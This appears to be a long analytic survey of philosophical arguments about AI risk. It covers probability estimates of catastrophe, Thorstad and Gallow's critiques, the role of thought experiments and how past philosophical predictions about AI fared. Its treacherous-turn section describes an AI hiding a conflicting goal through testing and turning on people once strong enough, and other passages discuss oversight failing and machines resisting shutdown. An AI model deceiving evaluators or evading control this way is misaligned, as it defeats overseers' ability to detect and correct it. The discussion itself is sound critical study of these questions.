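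Small changes to the probabilities have a large effect on the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2%. With the lowest and highest figures Carlsmith tried for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith discusses three reasons why multiplying probabilities like this can give too low an answer. First, when people judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. To judge how likely a trillion dollars of damage is, for instance, they have to picture a world in which companies badly want strategic systems and find safe ones much harder to build. Second, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will give an argument with ten premises at most a 35% chance, even if every premise is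 practically certain. Third, the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. So if his six probabilities are right, 5.1% is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

The answer can also be too high. An argument with only two premises, such as "people will build very powerful AI, and it will destroy them", may seem likelier than it is because the second premise leaves many steps unstated. Splitting the argument into six premises reduces this problem, but some of those may leave steps unstated too. Carlsmith also suspects that predictions as specific as his usually turn out wrong. He admits that the people he talks to most about AI are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, which could make all six of his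 probabilities too high.

To check for such distortions, Carlsmith restated the argument twice, first with three premises and then in terms of things going well, and got about the same answer. This is only slightly reassuring, because he had already settled on the first set of numbers and tried to make the others consistent with them.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four layers of protection:

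- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. The probability of this is:

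P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer only a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, while an optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The pessimist thus considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly say that the two differ this much about *survival*, which the optimist considers only about three times as likely.)

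Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's confidence is unreasonable because every layer faces a serious problem. Huge investment in AI makes a technical plateau doubtful, and competition between companies and countries makes a ban difficult. Powerful machines would have reasons to compete with people for resources and control, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Even someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will hold must believe that alignment and oversight together have at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk at or below 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

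This is a fair challenge to people who dismiss the danger without saying what will prevent it. However, the method shares some weaknesses with Carlsmith's. The result depends on the number of layers, so splitting oversight into two layers with a 50% chance each would halve the 6.25%. This figure is close to Carlsmith's 5.1% only by coincidence, since Cappelen and colleagues chose 50% as an illustration and considered the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070.

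The longer period matters a great deal for oversight. Suppose oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. Over 3,000 years, the chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if people learned from experience and halved the annual risk every ten years, that chance would be about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to rise again each time machines gain abilities that existing safeguards can't handle. They may be right, but this is a prediction about technology thousands of years from now.

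### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

Philosophers have also written some of the most careful objections to the case for AI risk. Thorstad rejects the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate:

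- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the power of computer chips rose eighteenfold.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the computation as a whole becomes only ten times faster.
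- Energy, money and the laws of physics impose limits.
- Better hardware doesn't produce a proportional gain in intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad then examines the arguments for rapid growth. Chalmers had mentioned that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that progress will stay fast.

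Bostrom offered a model:

rate of growth in intelligence = research effort / difficulty of improvement

Suppose a machine does its own research, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion.

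Bostrom supported the claim that difficulty falls by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months while research effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that effort had increased greatly, and that a computer's capacity isn't the same as its intelligence. The hardware evidence therefore suggests that difficulty rises.

Some defenders reply that the danger doesn't depend on such extreme growth. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

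This reply seems right, since a machine wouldn't have to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person to be dangerous. But it makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. Thorstad points out that slower progress would give people more time to react, and that defenders would have to explain how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, could permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's version doesn't assume an explosion, and Thorstad thinks it has not yet explained in enough detail how this would happen.

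The speed of progress also depends on facts that neither side can settle by analyzing concepts, such as whether a thousand copies of an excellent AI researcher would be worth a thousand different researchers. A reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that different researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies are identical. Its co-author replied that copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to settle for weaker ones. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by copies would be stuck with one person's blind spots.

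### Gallow on instrumental convergence

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first acquiring vast resources. To predict what a machine will do, we need to know what it would be rational for it to pursue.

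To investigate this, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But in more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that Sia tends to favor actions that leave less to chance, actions that allow more choices later and, in many cases, actions that preserve her present desires.

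A simple case shows the bias toward more choices. Suppose Sia can take one prize now or wait and choose one of four others. If each of the five prizes is equally likely to be her favorite, she will wait four times out of five.

However, wanting more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, she can be likely to play, because playing may lead to many more choices. Gallow finds no general bias toward self-preservation, resources or technology, and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of superintelligence.

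Bales and colleagues reply that real AI systems won't have random goals, because their goals will depend on how people design and train them. A system trained to maximize a company's profits, for example, would have more use for resources than most randomly chosen agents would. This is a good reply to Gallow's result, but it also weakens Bostrom's argument, which infers what a superintelligence would probably do from what would be useful for a wide range of goals. Gallow assumed random desires only for the sake of argument, and thinks people need to study what AI systems will actually want.

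Other critics reject different parts of the thesis. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that defenders of the thesis need to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

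### Müller and Cannon on orthogonality

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the argument for AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". According to Bales and colleagues, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The orthogonality thesis may be true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.
2. AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them.
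3. A system with general intelligence would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep whatever goal it started with.
4. So an AI system intelligent enough to threaten humanity couldn't have just any goal.

Bales and colleagues reply that people have general intelligence too, and that some have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. This counts against the third step. The second step is also doubtful, because hacking, planning and persuasion all seem to involve finding means to an end. A system that was very good at them might be dangerous even if it never questioned its goals. Still, the objection is useful because, to answer it, defenders of the argument must say which kind of intelligence they mean and use that meaning throughout.

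### What it means to "believe in AI risk"

Someone who says that philosophers believe in AI risk could mean that they expect a catastrophe, that they think the chance is too high to ignore, or only that they think the argument deserves study. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's view that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that everyone will die. Carlsmith's original figures imply something much less extreme. Even if people can build strategic systems and have strong incentives to do so, his other four probabilities give a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070:

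0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Someone could accept this figure and also agree with Gallow that catastrophe isn't the default outcome. A newspaper could describe that person as either a believer in AI risk or a skeptic.

Philosophers on both sides have also worked in some of the same places. Gallow drafted his critique as part of a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and Thorstad's began as a working paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Thorstad called the singularity hypothesis' growth assumptions "implausible" in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) but "undersupported" in the published abstract, which is a weaker charge because an undersupported claim may still be true. Field suggested that some AI researchers are skeptical because they don't know AI safety research, but that poorly explains why Gallow and Thorstad disagree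 with Bostrom.

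## What thought experiments can and cannot show

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to support, refute or clarify a claim. Several arguments about AI risk involve imagined machines, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker and Gallow's Sia. Scientists also use thought experiments, and philosophers of science disagree about how imagining something could teach anyone about the world.

### Galileo's falling stones

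Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reproduces a passage from 1638 in which Galileo asks what would happen if someone tied two stones together. Suppose the large stone falls at a speed of eight and the small one at a speed of four. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so on Aristotle's theory it should fall at more than eight. Since both can't be true, Galileo concludes that stones of the same material fall at the same speed, whatever their weight.

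In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies is an ordinary argument in disguise. In Norton's view, thinking can transform what people already know about nature but can't create new knowledge of it. Galileo's premises are Aristotle's rule, the fact that weights add up, and the everyday observation that a slow body drags on a faster one. The conclusion is only as good as these premises and the reasoning from them.

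James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that a few thought experiments give direct insight into laws of nature, much as some philosophers believe mathematicians perceive numbers. Galileo, for example, made no new observation when he moved from Aristotle's theory to his own. He didn't rely on logic alone either, because bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their color. A theory that said so would have led to no contradiction, since tying two red stones together doesn't make a redder stone. Brown accepts that such insights can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

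Norton and Brown agree that Galileo refuted Aristotle, but they disagree about the further step to the claim that all bodies fall at the same speed. Picha (2011) explains in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment* that Norton thinks this step needs a hidden premise, that speed depends only on weight. The premise is false in air because shape also matters. Galileo himself mentions that gold beaten into a thin leaf floats.

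The history supports Norton's view. *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (El Skaf 2018) reports that Galileo had used nearly the same story around 1590, when he believed that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their density. The story can't refute that theory, because a dense body tied to a less dense one makes a body of intermediate density, which should fall at an intermediate speed. Galileo later gave up the theory, partly because he observed that balls of gold and copper fall through air at almost the same speed, and that such differences shrink as the medium gets thinner. If the story let him see the true law directly, it is hard to explain why he missed it for decades.

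Norton also points out that people can often invent a second thought experiment with the opposite result. In one thought experiment, a helicopter's rotor is repeatedly doubled in radius and halved in rotation speed. With suitably shaped blades, each new rotor moves twice as much air per second at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. If this continues forever, an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn will still lift the helicopter. In the second, a small rotor that doesn't turn produces no lift, and doubling its size any number of times doesn't change that. Both thought experiments assume that what is true at every step remains true at infinity, and at least one must be wrong.

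When two thought experiments conflict, an outsider who accepts Norton's account can look for a false premise or a bad inference. On Brown's account, someone has misperceived a law, and it is unclear how anyone could tell who made the mistake. People know that eyesight fails in dim light, but nobody has a comparable list of conditions in which insight fails.

Picha also discusses Tamar Szabó Gendler, who thinks Norton's account leaves something out. An Aristotelian could escape the contradiction by claiming that the speed of two tied stones depends on how firmly they are joined. Anyone who pictures the stones dismisses this at once, whereas a bare argument needs an extra premise to exclude it. Picha replies that the argument supports its conclusion just as well once written out in full. Gendler may still be right about the psychology, but that is a reason for caution, because a vivid story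 can lead readers to accept a premise without noticing.

### Are philosophers' cases too strange to judge?

In many philosophical thought experiments, one of the premises is a judgment about the case itself, such as that Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge. Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, argues that philosophers should suspend judgment about most such cases. He thinks people are good at telling knowledge from ignorance, or right from wrong, in daily life. But philosophers' cases tend to have "disturbing properties" that interfere with these abilities:

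- They describe unusual situations.
- They separate things that normally go together. Smith, for example, has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck.
- They mix details that matter with details that don't, in a way that makes the two hard to separate.

Philosophers can't easily avoid this by choosing ordinary cases. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017), Machery argues that rival theories agree about everyday situations, so philosophers need strange ones to tell the theories apart.

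Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, replies that strangeness alone doesn't make a case hard to judge. There are no orange elephants, but if one is in a room and seven more walk in, everyone knows that the room contains eight. However, people can judge this case because they have a rule for counting that works for anything, and they have no such rule for deciding what a superintelligent machine would do.

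Hawke and Schoonen (2020) give a better reply in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, using a case with nothing strange in it. Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home, so he phones University Hospital and hears that a Mary Jones is a patient there. He concludes that his wife is in the hospital. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital across town after a heart attack. In a 2017 survey that Machery himself helped run, between 70% and 90% of people in nearly all of the 23 countries judged that Paul doesn't know his wife is in the hospital. The case refutes the same theory as Gettier's. Hawke and Schoonen still think that far-fetched cases call for more caution.

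Machery's warning therefore seems too broad for philosophy as a whole, but it applies well to imagined AI. Nobody has dealt with a machine far more intelligent than people in every respect, and Bostrom's paperclip maker separates great intelligence from the human motives that have always accompanied it. A reader's immediate reaction to such a machine is poor evidence of how the machine would behave.

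### Intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" in 1980 when criticizing the Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether computers can understand language. He meant a story that produces a strong reaction and leads people to treat that reaction as a conclusion. He worried that authors can distract readers from details that would change the reaction. He proposed varying each detail, like turning a knob, to see whether the reaction stays the same.

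Experimental philosophers do something similar when they vary the wording of a case, which Sytsma and colleagues call "turning the dials". In one experiment they describe, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked whether people can be morally responsible in a world where the past determines everything. Participants tended to say yes when they read about a particular person's behavior and no when they read a more abstract description. The amount of concrete detail affected the answer, but the experiment can't show which answer is right.

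A strong reaction to a thought experiment is fine if relevant details cause it. Most readers react strongly to Singer's pond story because a child's life matters more than a pair of shoes, which is the consideration Singer wants them to notice. Dennett came to accept that some intuition pumps are good, and in 2013 he published a book of them as tools for thinking. Horvath recommends that philosophers always give an argument for their verdict on a case, even when their intuition is strong. Readers can then check whether the verdict depends on the relevant details.

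### Four jobs for an imagined case

How much a story has to get right depends on what someone wants to do with it.

| Job | Example | What it takes to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Refute a universal claim | Gettier's case | The case must be possible, and the judgment about it must be right |
| Elicit a value judgment | Singer's drowning child | The reaction must not depend on irrelevant details, and the real situation must be similar in the ways that matter |
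| Show that something is possible | A space that is finite but has no edge | The description must contain no hidden contradiction and, if the claim is about what could really happen, must fit the laws of nature |
| Predict what will happen | A chain resting on two slopes | The premises must describe how such things actually behave, and the conditions in the story must actually occur |

People can wrongly judge something impossible because they have failed to imagine it. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite because, if it had an edge, someone could throw a spear at it. Either the spear would fly through, so there would be more space beyond, or something on the other side would stop it, and that thing would have to be in space too. Lucretius had not imagined that a finite space could have no edge. Brown notes that people have since learned to conceive of such a space,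 just as a circle has a limited length but no end.

Brown's example of a successful prediction is Simon Stevin's chain. Stevin, a Flemish engineer, imagined hanging a chain over a frictionless ridge with two unequal slopes and asked whether it would slide. He then imagined adding links underneath to make a closed loop. If the loop slid, each link would move into the place of an identical one, so the loop would have to keep sliding forever. People have ample evidence that perpetual motion doesn't happen, so the chain must stay still. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligent machines, so a prediction about them needs other support.

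### The paperclip maximizer

In Bostrom's story, the paperclip machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into facilities for making paperclips. The story contains these steps:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The machine is far better than people at achieving goals | Stipulation |
| Its only final goal is to make paperclips, and it keeps that goal | Stipulation |
| People use materials that could become paperclips, and might try to stop the machine | Ordinary knowledge about people |
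| The machine has a reason to take the materials and prevent people from interfering | Inference from the first three steps |
| It succeeds | Stipulation about how powerful it is |

Bostrom borrows little from human psychology, because he deliberately leaves out pity, boredom and doubt. Some of his critics borrow more when they object that such a clever machine would realize that paperclips are pointless, since they assume that it would share a human sense of what is worthwhile. But Bostrom does keep the familiar idea of a planner with one stable goal, and a real AI system may not have such a goal.

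The story works best as a counterexample to the claim that anything intelligent enough will be benevolent. Hawke and Schoonen describe how Williamson analyzes Gettier's reasoning, and the same pattern fits here:

1. A machine like this is possible.
2. If it existed, it would be extremely intelligent but not benevolent.
3. So it isn't true that anything intelligent enough will be benevolent.

The second premise follows from the description. The first depends on the orthogonality thesis, so the story won't persuade someone who agrees with Kant that a fully rational agent would be moral. Chess programs give the thesis some support, since they became better than any human player without becoming more moral, but their intelligence is narrow.

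It also helps to change one detail of the thought experiment, as Dennett suggests. If the machine's only goal were to cure cancer, it would still have a reason to take resources from people who were using them for anything else. The silly goal of making paperclips makes the story memorable, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

A counterexample doesn't establish how likely the exception is. The claim that every superintelligent machine would be benevolent is false whether one possible design in a billion is an exception or nearly all are. The story can still change someone's estimate of the risk by removing a reason for confidence. Suppose you are 90% sure that any superintelligent machine would be benevolent, and you think there would be a 10% chance of disaster if it weren't. Your overall estimate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the story convinces you that intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence,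 and you have no other reason to expect benevolence, your estimate should rise to 10%. But you assumed that 10% figure at the start, and you would need evidence other than the story to justify it.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes developers who test an AI system in a closed environment and plan to release it if it behaves well. The system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. He calls this a "treacherous turn".

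| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The system has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want | Stipulation |
| It cares about what will happen long after the tests | Stipulation |
| It knows that the developers would change it or shut it down if it misbehaved | Stipulation |
| It does better by cooperating for now | Inference from the first three steps |
| It can hide its goal without ever slipping up | Stipulation, and an easy one to miss |
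| It becomes strong enough to defeat people, and can tell when it has | Stipulation |
| It turns on them | Inference, provided that it expects to gain more this way than by continuing to cooperate |

The inferences require only a goal and the ability to plan. But readers may find the story believable because it reminds them of a prisoner who behaves well until parole, or a courtier who plots against a king. Such people have patience, resentment and a private self they hide from others. Readers' familiarity with them is not evidence that training gives a machine similar traits.

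Bostrom's story refutes the claim that a system is safe if it behaves well in every test. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their system has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a safe system would certainly pass their tests. If a dangerous system would certainly pass too, a pass leaves their estimate at 10%. If a dangerous system would fail half the time, a pass lowers it to about 5%. The tests are therefore useful only to the extent that dangerous systems sometimes fail them, which Bostrom's story stipulates they never do.

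Bostrom's story can't show how likely it is to come true. To estimate that, researchers would need to know whether training produces long-term goals that conflict with the developers' wishes, whether systems can tell tests from real use, and how well they can hide what they are doing. The story also leaves out the possibility that a system that gradually learned to deceive might get caught while it was still bad at it. Researchers have begun to look for deception in real models.

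### Pulling the plug

Skeptics have their own misleading thought experiment, in which someone walks over to a dangerous machine and unplugs it. The scene seems so easy to picture that further worry looks foolish.

The scenario in which someone switches off a dangerous machine includes several assumptions that most people never notice. The machine is in one place, with no copies elsewhere. Someone discovers the danger in time, has the authority to act, and isn't competing with a company or country that would keep its own machine running. No hospital or power grid depends on the machine, and it has done nothing to protect itself. People who imagine this scenario are drawing on their experience with toasters and desktop computers, which don't plan ahead.

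The treacherous turn and the unplugged machine are a pair of the kind Norton describes, in which each story contradicts what people tend to conclude from the other. Bostrom's story shows that people might not notice the danger in time, so they can't assume they could always switch the machine off. The skeptics' story shows that a machine with a dangerous goal might still be easy to stop, so a bad goal doesn't guarantee disaster. Which story is closer to the truth depends on how people build and use real systems.

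### When a story should change a belief about real systems

An imagined case should change your mind immediately if it refutes a universal claim you were relying on. A developer who thought that passing every test proved a system safe should give up that belief on hearing about the treacherous turn, even if no one has built such a system. Someone who had never considered that a machine might behave well for strategic reasons should also change their mind immediately.

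To change your estimate of what will actually happen, a story has to meet stricter conditions:

- You can list its stipulations, and have evidence that real systems meet them or will do so.
- The conclusion follows from those stipulations without help from motives that you have assumed because people have them.
- It survives changes to details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing paperclips with cancer cures.
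- You have looked for an equally plausible story with the opposite ending, and have some evidence that favors the first.

Researchers can still use a thought experiment to decide what to measure next when evidence supports only some of its stipulations. For example, an experiment showing that a model recognizes tests would support one stipulation of the treacherous turn but leave open whether the model has any goal to hide.

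## How philosophers' claims about AI have turned out

Philosophers have been making claims about AI since at least the 1960s, and some of these can now be compared with what machines later did. This comparison is one of the few direct ways to find out whether philosophers endorse true claims about AI more often than false ones. It is easy to do badly, because people remember old predictions imprecisely and judge them with hindsight.

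### How to score a claim

A review of well-known predictions offers a good model. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat any statement about future AI as a prediction if some observation could show it to be false. That includes claims that something is impossible and claims about what will happen if someone builds a certain kind of machine. Their practice suggests these rules:

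- Quote what the person wrote at the time, and ignore later explanations of what they meant.
- Decide whether the claim is about performance or about something that no behavior could reveal, such as whether a machine really understands what it says.
- Settle what would count against the claim before looking at the outcome. If the claim is conditional, nothing counts until the condition is met.
- Check the reasons as well as the conclusion, since people can be right by luck.
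- Let someone other than the author do the scoring.

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend on who arranges the assessment. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published ten years earlier. The volunteers judged them "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108 predictions and 127 out of 147.

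A handful of famous claims can't establish a success rate, even if they are scored carefully, because people remember predictions that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong and forget the sensible ones that attracted no attention. Armstrong and colleagues also looked at a broader sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Leaving aside dates after 2100, experts' predictions were about as scattered as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. But they didn't report separate results for philosophers, so these figures don't show how accurate philosophers were.

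### What Dreyfus said about chess

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, was the best-known early critic of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, he compared the field to the attempt to turn lead into gold. He criticized Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He added, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

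In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, Richard Greenblatt's new chess program. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the game record on *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gleefully reports that a newsletter printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

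He was right about that sentence, and later retellings have been less accurate than the newsletter. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but his passage about the child describes a single game. His own loss to Mac Hack isn't strong evidence of how well it played. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, but the chess coach who wrote *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) thinks he was simply a beginner. Mac Hack's win in a game at an amateur championship in Boston in 1967 is better evidence.

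Dreyfus retold the story of the ten-year-old in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the story less interesting than the fact that a program had since beaten Dreyfus.

Papert's better point was that Dreyfus had used the state of chess programs to support a view about the future. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each:

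| Area | Examples | Prospects, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Good |
| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Using a natural language, solving riddles | None |
| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Good |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, proofs in the harder parts of mathematics | Slight |

He wrote that "the boundary is near", and that significant progress in the two unpromising areas would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. These predictions about performance were wrong. IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion in 1997, and digital computers now translate and converse fluently. Simon was also wrong, because the computer chess champion he predicted came 30 years late.

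### Where Dreyfus was right

Dreyfus's reasons were better than his conclusion. The programs he criticized followed explicit rules about clearly defined items, and he argued that people don't handle everyday situations this way. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program would never finish if it checked every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

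He found a similar problem in language. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists largely of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that had to settle each word's meaning separately would first need to settle all the others. People avoid this circle by leaving meanings somewhat vague until they need more precision.

Armstrong and colleagues call these ideas "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. Ambiguity proved to be a serious obstacle for rule-based programs, and the field kept repeating the cycle Dreyfus had described, in which early success led to grand claims and then disappointment. His predictions were better than those of people with much stronger credentials. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, included some of the leading computer scientists of the day. They expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant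 advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues think an impartial observer would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

Dreyfus didn't foresee that a digital computer could learn to use context without anyone writing down the rules. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and in the process it becomes sensitive to how words affect one another's meaning. Dreyfus did consider simulating a brain as a way around explicit rules. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information, but nobody knew the equations that describe a brain, and he thought solving them would take far too long. Learned systems made this objection irrelevant, because their developers didn't need those equations.

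Papert noticed the gap in Dreyfus's argument in 1968. He complained that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

Dreyfus understood why rule-based AI was failing, but he was wrong to think that no other approach would succeed on digital computers. A defender could argue that AI succeeded by giving up the methods he attacked, and Bales and colleagues note that modern machine learning has moved beyond many of them. This is a good defense of his diagnosis, but his conclusion was about all digital computers, not just those that ran rule-based programs.

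### Lucas and the proofs of 2026

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a mind can't be a machine. His argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel had published 30 years earlier, and goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that proves theorems of arithmetic works like a formal system, which derives its theorems from fixed axioms by fixed rules.
2. For any consistent system of this kind, *S*, there is a sentence *G* that amounts to "*S* can't prove *G*". If *S* is consistent, it can't prove *G*, so *G* is true.
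3. A human mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, whichever machine it is.

The usual objection is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if* the system is consistent:

Con(*S*) → *G*

The system can prove this conditional statement too. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and perhaps nobody can know that about a machine as complicated as a human mind. Armstrong and colleagues add that Lucas treats a computer program as if it could instantly derive everything that follows from its axioms. Real programs have limited time and make mistakes, as people do.

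Whether or not the argument works, it concerns what minds are in principle and doesn't limit what machines can achieve in practice. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods*, which describes months of mathematical achievements by AI, mentions an Anthropic employee's announcement of a proof made with the help of the AI model Claude. Such achievements don't refute Lucas, who denied only that a formal system could prove its own Gödel sentence, not that it could prove difficult theorems.

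AI's success in mathematics counts against anyone who concluded from Gödel's theorem that machines would lack the insight needed for important mathematical work. It counts more directly against Dreyfus, who thought that proofs in the harder parts of mathematics required intuition and that digital computers were unlikely to find them.

Armstrong and colleagues also drew a weaker, testable prediction from Lucas's argument, that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI. Self-reference has not been one of the main obstacles so far. But Lucas didn't make this prediction himself, so its failure shouldn't count for much against him.

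### Claims that performance can't settle

John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and following written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The instructions are so good that people outside think his replies come from a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word, and he argues that a computer following the same instructions wouldn't either.

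Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't predict what computers will do, because he stipulates that the program behaves exactly like someone who understands Chinese. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, about 60% of the philosophers who were asked said that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and 16% said that it does. An outsider can't tell which group is right from how well or badly language models perform.

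Armstrong and colleagues try to get predictions out of Searle anyway, by looking at the intuitions behind his argument. They suggest three:

- Progress in understanding how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who manipulate symbols with labels such as "red" and "block" wrongly credit their programs with understanding, and will not succeed.
- A project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does.

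They consider the first two correct because researchers moved away from symbolic programs, and think it too early to judge the third. This seems generous to Searle. Researchers turned to systems that learn from data mainly because those systems worked better, not because philosophers had explained meaning. Searle's argument also applies to every program, so it gives no reason to expect one kind to succeed where another fails. The third prediction, about brain-like components, was too vague to score. Today's neural networks borrow an idea from the brain but run on ordinary digital chips, so it is unclear whether they count for or against it.

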